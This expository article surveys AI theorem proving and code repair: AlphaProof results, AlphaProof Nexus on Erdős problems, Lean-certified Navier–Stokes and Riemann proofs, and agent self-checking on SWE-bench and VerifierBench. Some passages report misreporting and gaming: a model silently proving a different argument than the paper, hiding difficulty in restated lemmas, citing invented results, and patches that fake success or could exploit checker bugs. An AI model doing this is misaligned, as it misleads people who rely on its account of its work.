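Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had formalised in Lean. The miniF2F problems come from high-school contests. The formal-imo set contains 258 past IMO problems, none in geometry, for which Mathlib lacked some basic definitions. PutnamBench-test has 189 problems from the Putnam Competition, a North American contest for undergraduates. The budgets in this table are averages per problem and exclude the original training.

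| Method | Budget per problem | miniF2F-test | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| With test-time learning | 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| With test-time learning | 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Even with the smallest budget, AlphaProof proved far more of PutnamBench-test than the best earlier system, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which had proved 5.3%. These figures measure the ability to prove answers more than the ability to find them, since the formal statements in the published Putnam examples already contain the answer, such as the value 3π/8 for an integral.

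Raising the search budget from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, added 10.5 percentage points on formal-imo and 11.5 on PutnamBench-test. Test-time learning with 500 TPU days added another 14.6 and 16.7 points, but used a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour search. Hubert and colleagues report no result for search alone at that budget. If search had kept gaining at the same rate for every tenfold increase in computation, it would have reached about 56% on formal-imo and 53% on PutnamBench-test. Test-time learning scored only two or three points higher. Search may well have levelled off before reaching that budget, in which case the real advantage of test-time learning is larger.

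The results for individual subjects in Hubert and colleagues' supplement are better evidence that learning adds something. On the 18 linear algebra problems in PutnamBench-test, the larger search budget raised the solve rate only from 16.5% to 16.7%. After 500 TPU days of test-time learning, the rate was 38.9%, or seven problems instead of three. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that more search helps little when the network almost never proposes the step a proof needs.

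These gains required a lot of computation. The formal-imo test used 500 TPU days on each of 258 problems, or about 129,000 TPU days in total, compared with 80,000 for the main training.

### The 2024 olympiad

Past IMO problems are an imperfect test because the text the network first trained on may have included solutions in ordinary language. Google DeepMind excluded Lean code from that text, but a written solution can still reveal the idea of a proof. The 2024 contest avoided this problem because the team stopped the main training and fixed all settings before the organisers released the questions.

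Experts then translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. The contest's judges had said they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems. In a side experiment, Google DeepMind's automatic translator also produced correct statements for problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof later solved.

Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 candidate answers for each, using Python to help with calculations, and the correct one was always among them. AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

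The wording of problem 6 suggests why. As Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, gives it, the problem concerns functions $f$ on the rational numbers such that, for every $x$ and $y$,

$$f(x+f(y)) = f(x)+y \quad\text{or}\quad f(f(x)+y) = x+f(y).$$

The contestant must find the smallest $c$ such that $f(r)+f(-r)$ never takes more than $c$ different values for any such function. The answer is 2. A single function that gives two values refutes the answer 1. Refuting 3 or any larger number requires proving the upper bound, that no function gives more than two values. By contrast, a wrong answer to a "find all numbers such that..." question can often be refuted with a single counterexample.

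Once it had the right answers, AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of test-time learning on each. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, gave the proofs full marks. Only five contestants had solved problem 6. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

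Together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. The score shows what they could prove, but they might not have won a medal under the contestants' time limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions for all six problems.

Neither system solved problem 3 or problem 5, both from combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging discrete objects. Problem 5 was hard even to state in Lean, and the experts failed to state it on the first day. In the problem, a snail named Turbo must cross a grid with hidden monsters, and the task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees success. People immediately understand what it means for Turbo to have a strategy, but in Lean someone has to define an attempt, what Turbo learns from it, and how a strategy uses that information to choose the next path.

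AlphaProof's input format made such statements more awkward. Reservoir's *IMO Lean formalization conventions* notes that the 2024 statements put everything into a single theorem, with each definition rewritten as an assumption. In 2025, Opt's *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* drew attention to a claim that agents using OpenAI's models had solved one of the two combinatorics problems, but it was unclear whether they had a proof in Lean.

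### Why combinatorics lagged behind

The two failures in 2024 match the benchmark results. On formal-imo, AlphaProof's solve rates by subject were:

| Budget per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

With 360,000 times the computation, the success rate rose by 37 points in number theory and by 9 in combinatorics. Lean's kernel checks proofs equally strictly in both subjects, and experts wrote the test statements by hand, so neither a weaker check nor automatic translation explains the gap. An exact check is therefore not enough for high success rates, even with a very large amount of computation.

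The training data may account for part of the difference. On the 50 IMO problems used to test it, the translator correctly formalised 81.3% of the algebra problems and 76.9% of the number theory problems, but only 33.3% of the combinatorics problems. AlphaProof could still learn from the mistranslated statements, but it may have learned less from them about the reasoning that combinatorics requires. If so, the gap is partly due to a weakness in AlphaProof's proposals that better training could reduce.

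Lean also helps more in some subjects than in others. Procedures such as `nlinarith` can finish many algebraic arguments in one step. A combinatorics proof often depends on a construction, such as a strategy for Turbo, made from objects that the problem defines. Lean will accept any construction of the right type, even a useless one, and it may take many more steps to discover that the proof can't be completed. Early checking then removes few bad ideas, so the network has to estimate which constructions are promising.

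Combinatorics problems may also be harder, since the benchmark does not match difficulty across subjects. Training a version of AlphaProof on many more correctly translated combinatorics problems, while keeping the search the same, would show how much of the gap comes from the training data.

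## Language-model agents with Lean in research mathematics

AlphaProof depended on a network that Google DeepMind trained specifically to prove theorems in Lean. Its successor, AlphaProof Nexus, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model, for most of the work and attempts unsolved problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of the system, ranging from a simple loop between the model and Lean to an elaborate evolutionary search.

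### The basic loop

The user supplies a Lean file that contains the statement to prove, with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. Markers show which parts the model may edit. The model can add definitions, lemmas and proof steps, but it can't change the statement. If the problem is a yes-or-no question, the model also fills in the answer.

The simplest version, the basic agent, works as follows:

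1. The model edits the file with a search-and-replace tool.
2. Lean compiles the file and returns any error messages, and the model edits again.
3. When the model ends the session, a tool called SafeVerify checks that the statement is still the original one and that the proof adds no axioms. If this check fails, the agent goes back to the previous version of the file.
4. If the file still contains `sorry`, the model adds a comment about what it has learned, and a new session starts from that file.

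Several copies of this loop run in parallel, each repairing its own attempts without sharing anything with the others. All of them stop when one finds a proof.

The placeholder lets the model test a plan before working out the details. The model can state three lemmas, leave each one unproved, and derive the theorem from them. If Lean accepts the derivation, only the lemmas still need to be proved.

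### Adding AlphaProof and evolution

The more elaborate agents can call AlphaProof to fill a gap, or share unfinished proofs through an evolutionary search. The full agent does both.

Google DeepMind limits AlphaProof in this role to a short tree search, typically 400 simulations, without the test-time learning used for the olympiad. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A disproof is especially useful because the model can then abandon the false lemma.

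An example session on problem 125 from the catalogue of Paul Erdős's open problems shows how the model uses these results. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem asks whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, however large N gets. The model outlined a proof that they don't. AlphaProof proved three of its lemmas in ten minutes, but not the one containing the main difficulty. The model then split that lemma in two. One part finds powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, and the other shows that the sums leave gaps at those sizes. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved all the remaining steps in under three minutes.

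The evolutionary search borrows its design from AlphaEvolve, which ranks programs by a numerical score. Lean gives no such score for an unfinished proof, so a smaller model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares up to seven unfinished proofs at a time and ranks them by clarity, novelty and how plausible the unproved parts are. The system converts the rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess. New sessions start from proofs that have high ratings or that the system has rarely tried. The ratings reflect only a language model's judgment, but SafeVerify must still accept the finished file.

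### Results on open problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains the catalogue, which lists more than 1,200 problems posed by Erdős and his collaborators. When Google DeepMind ran the full agent, 353 of the problems had formal statements in a public collection. The agent spent up to 3,000 sessions on each of these and solved nine, or 2.5%. Two of the nine are parts of a single problem that had been open since 1970. The problem is to find infinite sets of whole numbers that are fairly dense even though no member divides the sum of two larger ones. Another two are variants of listed problems, one of them a generalisation that Erdős never posed.

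The team also took 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and had Gemini translate them into Lean. Before the agent could attempt a conjecture, it had to prove that the formal definition of the sequence produced the first few terms listed in the encyclopedia. This works like a unit test for the definition, but it can't catch a mistake in the formal statement of the conjecture. The agent proved 44 conjectures (8.9%) that reviewers judged to be correctly translated and previously unproven.

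Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computation, excluding the 344 failures. If a failed search cost as much as a successful one, including the failures would make the cost per solution about 39 times as high. It may be higher still, because a failed search runs to its limit.

In a collaboration on optimisation, the team marked an algorithm's schedule of learning rates as editable, so the agent could search for a method as well as a proof. The agent found a new schedule and proved that the algorithm converges faster with it than earlier work had shown.

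### What the basic agent's success says about elaborate search

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried the simpler agents on the nine Erdős problems that the full agent had solved. The basic agent solved all nine. In a detailed cost comparison on six of them, the basic agent cost two to five times as much as the full agent on problems 125 and 138, but only about half as much on the other four. Giving the basic agent access to AlphaProof made it more efficient on two problems and made no clear difference on the rest.

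The basic agent's perfect record is striking because the test favoured the full agent, which had already solved all nine problems. But nobody ran the basic agent on all 353. It might have missed some of the nine under the original budget, or solved problems that the full agent failed on. The result fits the pattern in programming contests, where OpenAI's o3 did without the selection procedure built for o1-ioi. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that when they planned the run, simple loops had done poorly on competition problems. They attribute the improvement to better models and the compiler's feedback, and expect the full agent's remaining advantage to shrink.

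It is unclear how much the feedback contributed to these results. Neither AlphaProof on its own nor the basic loop with two smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine problems. All of these systems had Lean, so exact feedback was not enough without a strong model. An experiment in which Gemini 3.1 Pro works in ordinary language and Lean is run only at the end would help isolate the effect of feedback, but it is missing. Other systems have solved some Erdős problems that way.

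Lean's feedback is limited because it accepts an outline with `sorry` in it whether the gap is routine or as hard as the original problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues read the highest-rated unfinished proofs for a sample of unsolved problems and found that the model had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words. Telling it not to do so didn't help. In other cases, it left a lemma unproved, calling it a known result, but the result was invented.

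### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Nexus also exposed statements that didn't mean what mathematicians had intended. Several Erdős problems concern the density of a set, meaning the share of the numbers up to N that belong to it as N grows. A set has a natural density only if that share settles on one value. For the set of numbers whose first digit is 1, the share is about 11% at N = 999 and about 56% at N = 1,999, and it keeps swinging between those values. This set has no natural density, but it has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9, which are the limits of the swing. Whether it "has positive density" therefore depends on the definition.

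Problem 125 and part of problem 741 originally used the word "density" without specifying which kind, and the agent first proved versions that used natural density. The catalogue now specifies lower density for problem 125 and upper density for that part of problem 741, and the agent solved those versions too.

Something similar happened with problem 57 on a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green, which asks whether two classes of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green told the team he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample. The team wrote a Lean statement that the counterexample works, and the agent proved that statement.

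Lean could not have caught any of these mismatches, so experts on the team compared the formal statement with the original conjecture after every Erdős solution.

### Navier–Stokes: Lean after the search

Nexus uses Lean both to guide the search and to certify the result. The accounts of the most famous AI proofs of autumn 2026 document Lean's use only for certification.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always remains smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it does not, because the speed of a fluid that starts at rest and feels only a smooth force can grow without limit in a finite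 time.

OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a breakdown, and it passed the most useful ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They found the proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean and verify it.

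OpenAI does not mention any use of Lean during those 88 hours. The agents may have used it, since they could run code, but the separate formalisation suggests that they mostly reasoned in ordinary language. GPT-6 Astra almost certainly relied on Lean's error messages while it wrote the formal version, but that feedback would have helped it formalise a proof rather than find one.

The search also started from a good approach, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined infinitely many smooth layers to build flows that break down, but their method needed a force that wasn't smooth. The AI proof removed that requirement. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computation at several million dollars.

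Anthropic used Lean in a similar way for an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function. It says two of its mathematicians examined Claude's argument while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version. It also reports that the Lean version passed comparator, the tool that checks a proof against a trusted copy of the statement.

### When the paper and the Lean code disagree

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed that the Lean code OpenAI published with a paper does not verify the paper, though readers could easily assume that it does.

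They begin with a small example, the claim that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorises the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without noting the change, and returned a valid Lean proof. That proof does not confirm the original argument.

They found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes files. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of one function using $m+4$ derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem requires $m+5$. The Lean proof requires the extra derivative because it sums a series whose terms shrink like the inverse fourth power of the frequency, while the paper uses the inverse third power. For a bound on the effect of pressure, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method.

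Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to how the system judges success. It revises the Lean code, using the paper as a guide, until Lean accepts a proof of the main theorem. Lean doesn't check whether the proof follows the paper, and if the paper contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Lean is useful in a search for the same reason, since it accepts any valid proof.

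They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. The extra derivative may well be harmless, since the functions have derivatives of every order. But a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 as printed has to check it by hand. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). That would explain the mismatch, but it would also mean that Lean has not checked the written proof.

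The study also argues that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. People can still compare a particular paper with its translation.

Some new tools make that comparison easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) links each assumption in a Lean theorem to the corresponding phrase in the paper, so the author can confirm the match without reading the Lean proof. It also marks assumptions that the paper leaves implicit. In one paper by the tool's developers, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two minor ones that could not be repaired. *Unit* (2026), a proof checker, reports where the names, lemmas and steps of a formal proof correspond to those of a detailed written one, and leaves the judgement to the reader.

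### Seventeen million lines for the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis says that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. Alpöge published only a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, so there was no full written proof that could differ from the Lean code.

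The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

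As with Navier–Stokes, Lean's documented role is to certify the finished argument. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge dates the discovery to 15 November, five days before he released the code. Claude almost certainly compiled the code repeatedly to produce that much working Lean, but it is unknown whether an error message ever changed the mathematical idea.

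The Lean and Mathlib communities announced a day later that both the statement and the proof were correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describe the checks:

| What might have gone wrong | How people checked |
|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't the Riemann Hypothesis | Experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib |
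| The code proves some other statement | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's, using a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
| The proof assumes something unproved | A list of every axiom behind the five main theorems showed only Lean's three standard ones |
| Someone altered the library | All 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte |
| Lean's kernel has a bug | Several separately written checkers also accepted the proof |
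| The code interferes with the checker | The checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof that contains no runnable code |

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but the verdicts came from the checkers rather than the agent. Dozens of other people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Techno-Science reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

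To trust the result, people had to examine only the final statement and the definitions it uses, not all 17 million lines. Lean checks every intermediate lemma, so an odd or badly named one does no harm if the final theorem follows from it. Anthropic divided the work in the same way when Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. People wrote the one-line statement, and the agents wrote everything else.

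The definitions behind the Riemann statement also predate the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that formally stated the hypothesis and also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. This is good evidence that the definitions are right, since a badly wrong one would probably have made the proof of this known theorem fail. It also helps that Loeffler and Stoll had no AI proof in view that they might have shaped the statement to suit.

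The axiom check covers any leftover `sorry` and a less obvious shortcut, the `native_decide` tactic. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that this tactic relies on Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel, for part of the proof check.

### Bugs in the checker

Lean's kernel is small, but it has had bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that people discovered several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers within a short time. Some Lean users worried that an agent might exploit one instead of finding a proof. Breitner says he has yet to see an agent try this unless someone had asked it to.

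The usual defence is to export the proof and run it through checkers that different people have written in different programming languages. A public site, the Lean Kernel Arena, lists 36 of them. One checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes to check the whole Riemann proof. Cross-checking works because two separately written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug. It gives less protection against a flaw in Lean's logic, because all the checkers apply the same rules.

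Breitner's own checker, con-leche, deals with both problems. It has a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. A second checker, con-ron, has a similar proof. Both accepted the Riemann proof. The result is now much less likely to be wrong because of an error in Lean than it would have been a year earlier, when people could only compare unverified checkers.

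### Certainty without understanding

Mathematicians have mostly accepted the Riemann result, and their main objection is that nobody understands it. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Alpöge admits that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and warns that his summary of them "might make zero sense". The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of mathematicians' shared values, says that proofs should provide understanding as well as certainty.

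The complaint applies to shorter proofs too. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University worked with Alpöge on the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids. They had a Lean-verified proof by late August, but Buckmaster told readers that the first AI-written version was "the most horrendous I have ever read". Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said at a Royal Society meeting in October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

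In reply, Alpöge says that the Lean code should settle any doubt about correctness, and that he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. Rubinstein has already published a draft explanation of the methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Tsoukalas and colleagues argue that formal proofs can make human review easier, because experts can skip the steps that Lean has checked. Their mathematician collaborators found that even failed attempts improved their understanding of a problem. But those attempts were outlines with a few visible gaps, and it is doubtful that the same holds for 175,187 files.

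The Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding a prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the proof historic but said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge should receive the money.

A certificate at least gives outsiders something to test. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence part of another Millennium Problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe particles. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so other mathematicians can't read it or run a checker on it.

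## Software agents that run code inside a repository

An agent that fixes ordinary software usually has only an English description of the problem, whereas an agent that works in Lean can check at any time whether it has proved the formal statement. The software agent works in a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history, and can run any program there. But it can't determine for certain whether the bug is gone by running any of them, so it has to choose or write its own checks.

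SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for such agents, uses real GitHub issues that developers have since fixed. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and submits a patch (a set of changes to the files). The benchmark then runs hidden tests. Some fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, which helps catch patches that break something else.

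### One repair from start to finish

In this invented example, a project has a function that checks the names of releases:

```python
def parse_tag(tag):
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[a-z0-9]+", tag):
        raise ValueError(f"invalid tag: {tag}")
    return tag
```

A user reports that `parse_tag("v2-beta")` fails, although the documentation allows hyphens. An agent might fix it like this:

| What the agent does | What comes back |
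|---|---|
| Searches the repository for "invalid tag" | One match, in the function above |
| Writes a script that calls `parse_tag("v2-beta")` and runs it | `ValueError: invalid tag: v2-beta` |
| Changes the pattern to `[a-z0-9-]+` and runs the script again | No error |
| Runs the project's existing tests | One failure: `parse_tag("-beta")` should raise an error, but doesn't |
| Changes the pattern to `[a-z0-9]+(-[a-z0-9]+)*` | |
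| Runs the script and the tests again | Everything passes |
| Submits the patch | |

Running the script before the edit confirms that it reproduces the bug. If the script had passed then, a pass after the edit wouldn't have shown that the edit fixed anything. The existing test then reveals that a name can't start with a hyphen, a requirement the issue doesn't mention. The test's failure message includes the input, so the agent can keep the main idea of the edit and correct one detail.

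The patch can still fail the hidden tests because of a bug that nothing the agent ran would have revealed. Suppose another function, `rename_tag`, has its own copy of the old pattern and a different error message, so the agent's search missed it. If the developers fixed both functions, a hidden test may rename a release to "v2-beta", and the agent's patch will fail.

Many agents rarely check their work. In the runs reported in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a recognisable check followed only 6% to 14% of file-editing turns before the next edit or the end of the run.

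### From 2% to over 90%

The SWE-bench paper reported in October 2023 that the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the issues. Claude 2 received a few files picked by a search program and wrote a patch without running any code. In 2024, the SWE-agent harness gave GPT-4 Turbo tools to search the repository, edit files and run programs. The model solved 12.5% of the issues, compared with 1.3% when it worked from retrieved files alone.

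Most later results are for SWE-bench Verified, the human-reviewed set of 500 issues. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The second score leaves almost no room for improvement, given the 26 issues that no submitted system had solved. Scores on Verified are not strictly comparable with earlier scores on the original SWE-bench, because the reviewers removed issues with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. Some of the fixes may also have been in the newer models' training data.

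The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo holds the model fixed, so that gain came from the harness. But SWE-agent introduced searching, editing and running code together, so the result doesn't show how much of it came from execution feedback.

Much of the later improvement seems to come from better models. Two studies used mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness that gives the model little more than a command line. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim et al., 2026) reports a 37.8% success rate on SWE-bench Verified for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy et al., 2026) reports 75.5% for the newer MiniMax-M2.7. Their settings may have differed, but the 38-point gap is far larger than either study's gains from better checking.

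Some of the model's ability also comes from execution feedback, because developers train coding models on tasks where tests decide the reward. Mohsin and colleagues' training relied heavily on such rewards and raised their model's score from 31.9% to 43.0% on 270 issues it had not trained on. To measure what feedback adds during a repair, a study has to keep the model and harness fixed and change only the checks.

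### Varied attempts and repeated self-checks

Mohsin and colleagues did this with Qwen3-Coder-30B before training it. They ran several procedures on all 500 issues, and counted a step for each interaction between the agent and its tools:

| Procedure | Issues solved | Steps in total |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 189 (37.8%) | 41,332 |
| Submit a patch, then review it up to three times | 184 (36.8%) | 189,371 |
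| List likely places for the bug, then try one in each attempt | 210 (42.0%) | 138,424 |
| Try again, avoiding places where a fix has failed | 225 (45.0%) | 131,680 |
| Eight attempts | 234 (46.8%) | 275,943 |
| Run the agent's script with and without each patch | 264 (52.8%) | 132,697 |

Repeated self-review used more than four times as many steps as a single attempt and solved slightly fewer issues. The agent could read the repository, run tests and revise its patch, but between 78% and 85% of the reviews changed no code. It almost always kept its first guess about where to make the change.

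Mohsin and colleagues got much more variety by giving the agent eight different sets of instructions on how to solve a problem. At least one of the eight led to a correct patch for 305 issues (61.0%). This figure is coverage, so a real system would still have to pick one patch, as with the 250 attempts per issue on SWE-bench Lite.

The procedure in the last row of the table picks patches by running the agent's own script with and without each patch. If the script fails without the patch and passes with it, the patch has changed the behaviour that the script tests. If it passes both times, the script never reproduced the bug, so the system gives the patch no credit and stops searching there. The system also runs the project's existing tests, checks that the script executes the changed lines, and ends the search early if the result is strong.

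Without the second run, the success rate fell from 52.8% to 47.4%. This is good evidence that execution feedback helps, because the model and the rest of the system stayed the same. A more capable model might gain less from the rule, since it may already reproduce bugs properly. The rule also gives only a weak guarantee that an edit is correct. In the example above, the agent's first edit would pass because the script tries only "v2-beta", but the existing test for "-beta" exposes the mistake.

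Before training, the agent wrote poor tests. The median test contained no assertions, which are statements that compare a result with an expected value, so it could fail only if something crashed. On a shared set of patches, the agent's tests accepted 68% of the correct patches and 30% of the incorrect ones.

Mohsin and colleagues then trained the model to write tests that catch deliberately damaged versions of its own patches. In one example, they made eight damaged versions of a fix to a rule that had rejected a legal character. A test that only confirms the reported input now works catches at most one of the eight. To catch the rest, tests must check for exact expected results on inputs chosen to expose different faults. After training, the tests rejected 87.4% of the incorrect patches in the shared set and accepted 80% of the correct ones.

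Using the trained tests while the original model still wrote the patches raised the success rate from 31.9% to 36.5%, so better checks helped even without a better patch writer. Replacing only the model that wrote the patches raised it to 38.5%. Replacing both raised it to 43.0%, a gain roughly equal to the sum of the two separate gains.

### Whether agents can write sound checks

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents write verifiers, separately from how well they solve tasks. Each agent received a task and its environment and, instead of solving the task, wrote a program that should accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The benchmark has 222 tasks, including 47 issues from SWE-bench Verified. For each of those issues, Yin and colleagues ran the agent's program on a set of valid and invalid patches. The 47 sets contain 190 valid and 444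 invalid patches in total, and some of the invalid ones are attempts to cheat, for example by faking a sign of success.

All 19 models worked in the same harness. These are results for the 47 software issues:

| Model | Valid patches accepted | Invalid patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 79.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.5% | 95.6% |
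| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| Average of all 19 models | 40.2% | 90.6% |

The high rejection rates are less impressive than they look, because a program that rejects everything gets 100% in that column, and many of the programs did reject everything. Yin and colleagues examined nine models in detail and found that, across all the kinds of tasks, 88% to 96% of the wrongly rejected solutions came from programs that had rejected every solution to their task.

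One faulty check concerned an issue in Django, a web framework. GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`. The issue contained no such rule, and all four valid patches changed a file with that name. The agent tested its program, but the patch it used as a correct example changed a different file, `query.py`. It fixed several technical faults until the program accepted this patch and rejected a bad one. None of these tests triggered the faulty rule, and testing more patches to `query.py` would not have exposed it either.

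In other cases, the agent submitted a program that had never accepted any solution. Agents had 20 runs in the environment for both exploring the task and testing their program, and some used them up too early. With more reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used all 20 runs on 77 of 127 tasks, up from 4, and its overall score barely changed.

VerifierBench holds a verifier to a higher standard than a single repair does. An agent that checks only its own patch to `query.py` can forbid changes to `__init__.py` without losing anything, but a system that chooses among patches from eight different approaches would discard correct fixes in unexpected places if it applied the same rule.

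Scores here depend on the harness too. Yin and colleagues add the acceptance and rejection rates and subtract 100, so a program that rejects everything scores zero. Over all 222 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 in the common harness and 66.2 in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 52.9 in the common harness to 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex. The harnesses also used different reasoning settings, which may explain part of the change, but such large differences for the same model make it risky to credit a score to the model alone.

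### When to check, and who should do it

Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of adding checks to an agent's work. They used seven models, about 30 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The table gives the average change on SWE-bench Verified for each group of designs:

| When the check happens | Change in success rate (points) | Cost compared with no added checks |
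|---|---|---|
| Instructions to verify, given at the start | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 0.94 times |
| Reminders while the agent works | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 0.89 times |
| A demand for more checking when the agent tries to finish | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.56 times if the harness rejects the work |
| A separate model reviews the work before acceptance | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.04 times |

The reviewing model, or critic, was the inexpensive Qwen3.7-Plus. It started fresh with the task and the agent's changes, and in two of the four designs it also received a record of the agent's steps. It could run its own checks but not change the work, and it sent its findings back to the agent. On Terminal-Bench, the critic raised the success rate by 5.9 to 9.5 points.

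In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to translate a COBOL program into Python. The translation passed the agent's own tests, which covered valid and invalid transactions. A critic then tried a case the agent had not considered, a transaction that made a balance fall below zero, and the Python program wrote a minus sign where the COBOL format has no room for one. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed the hidden tests.

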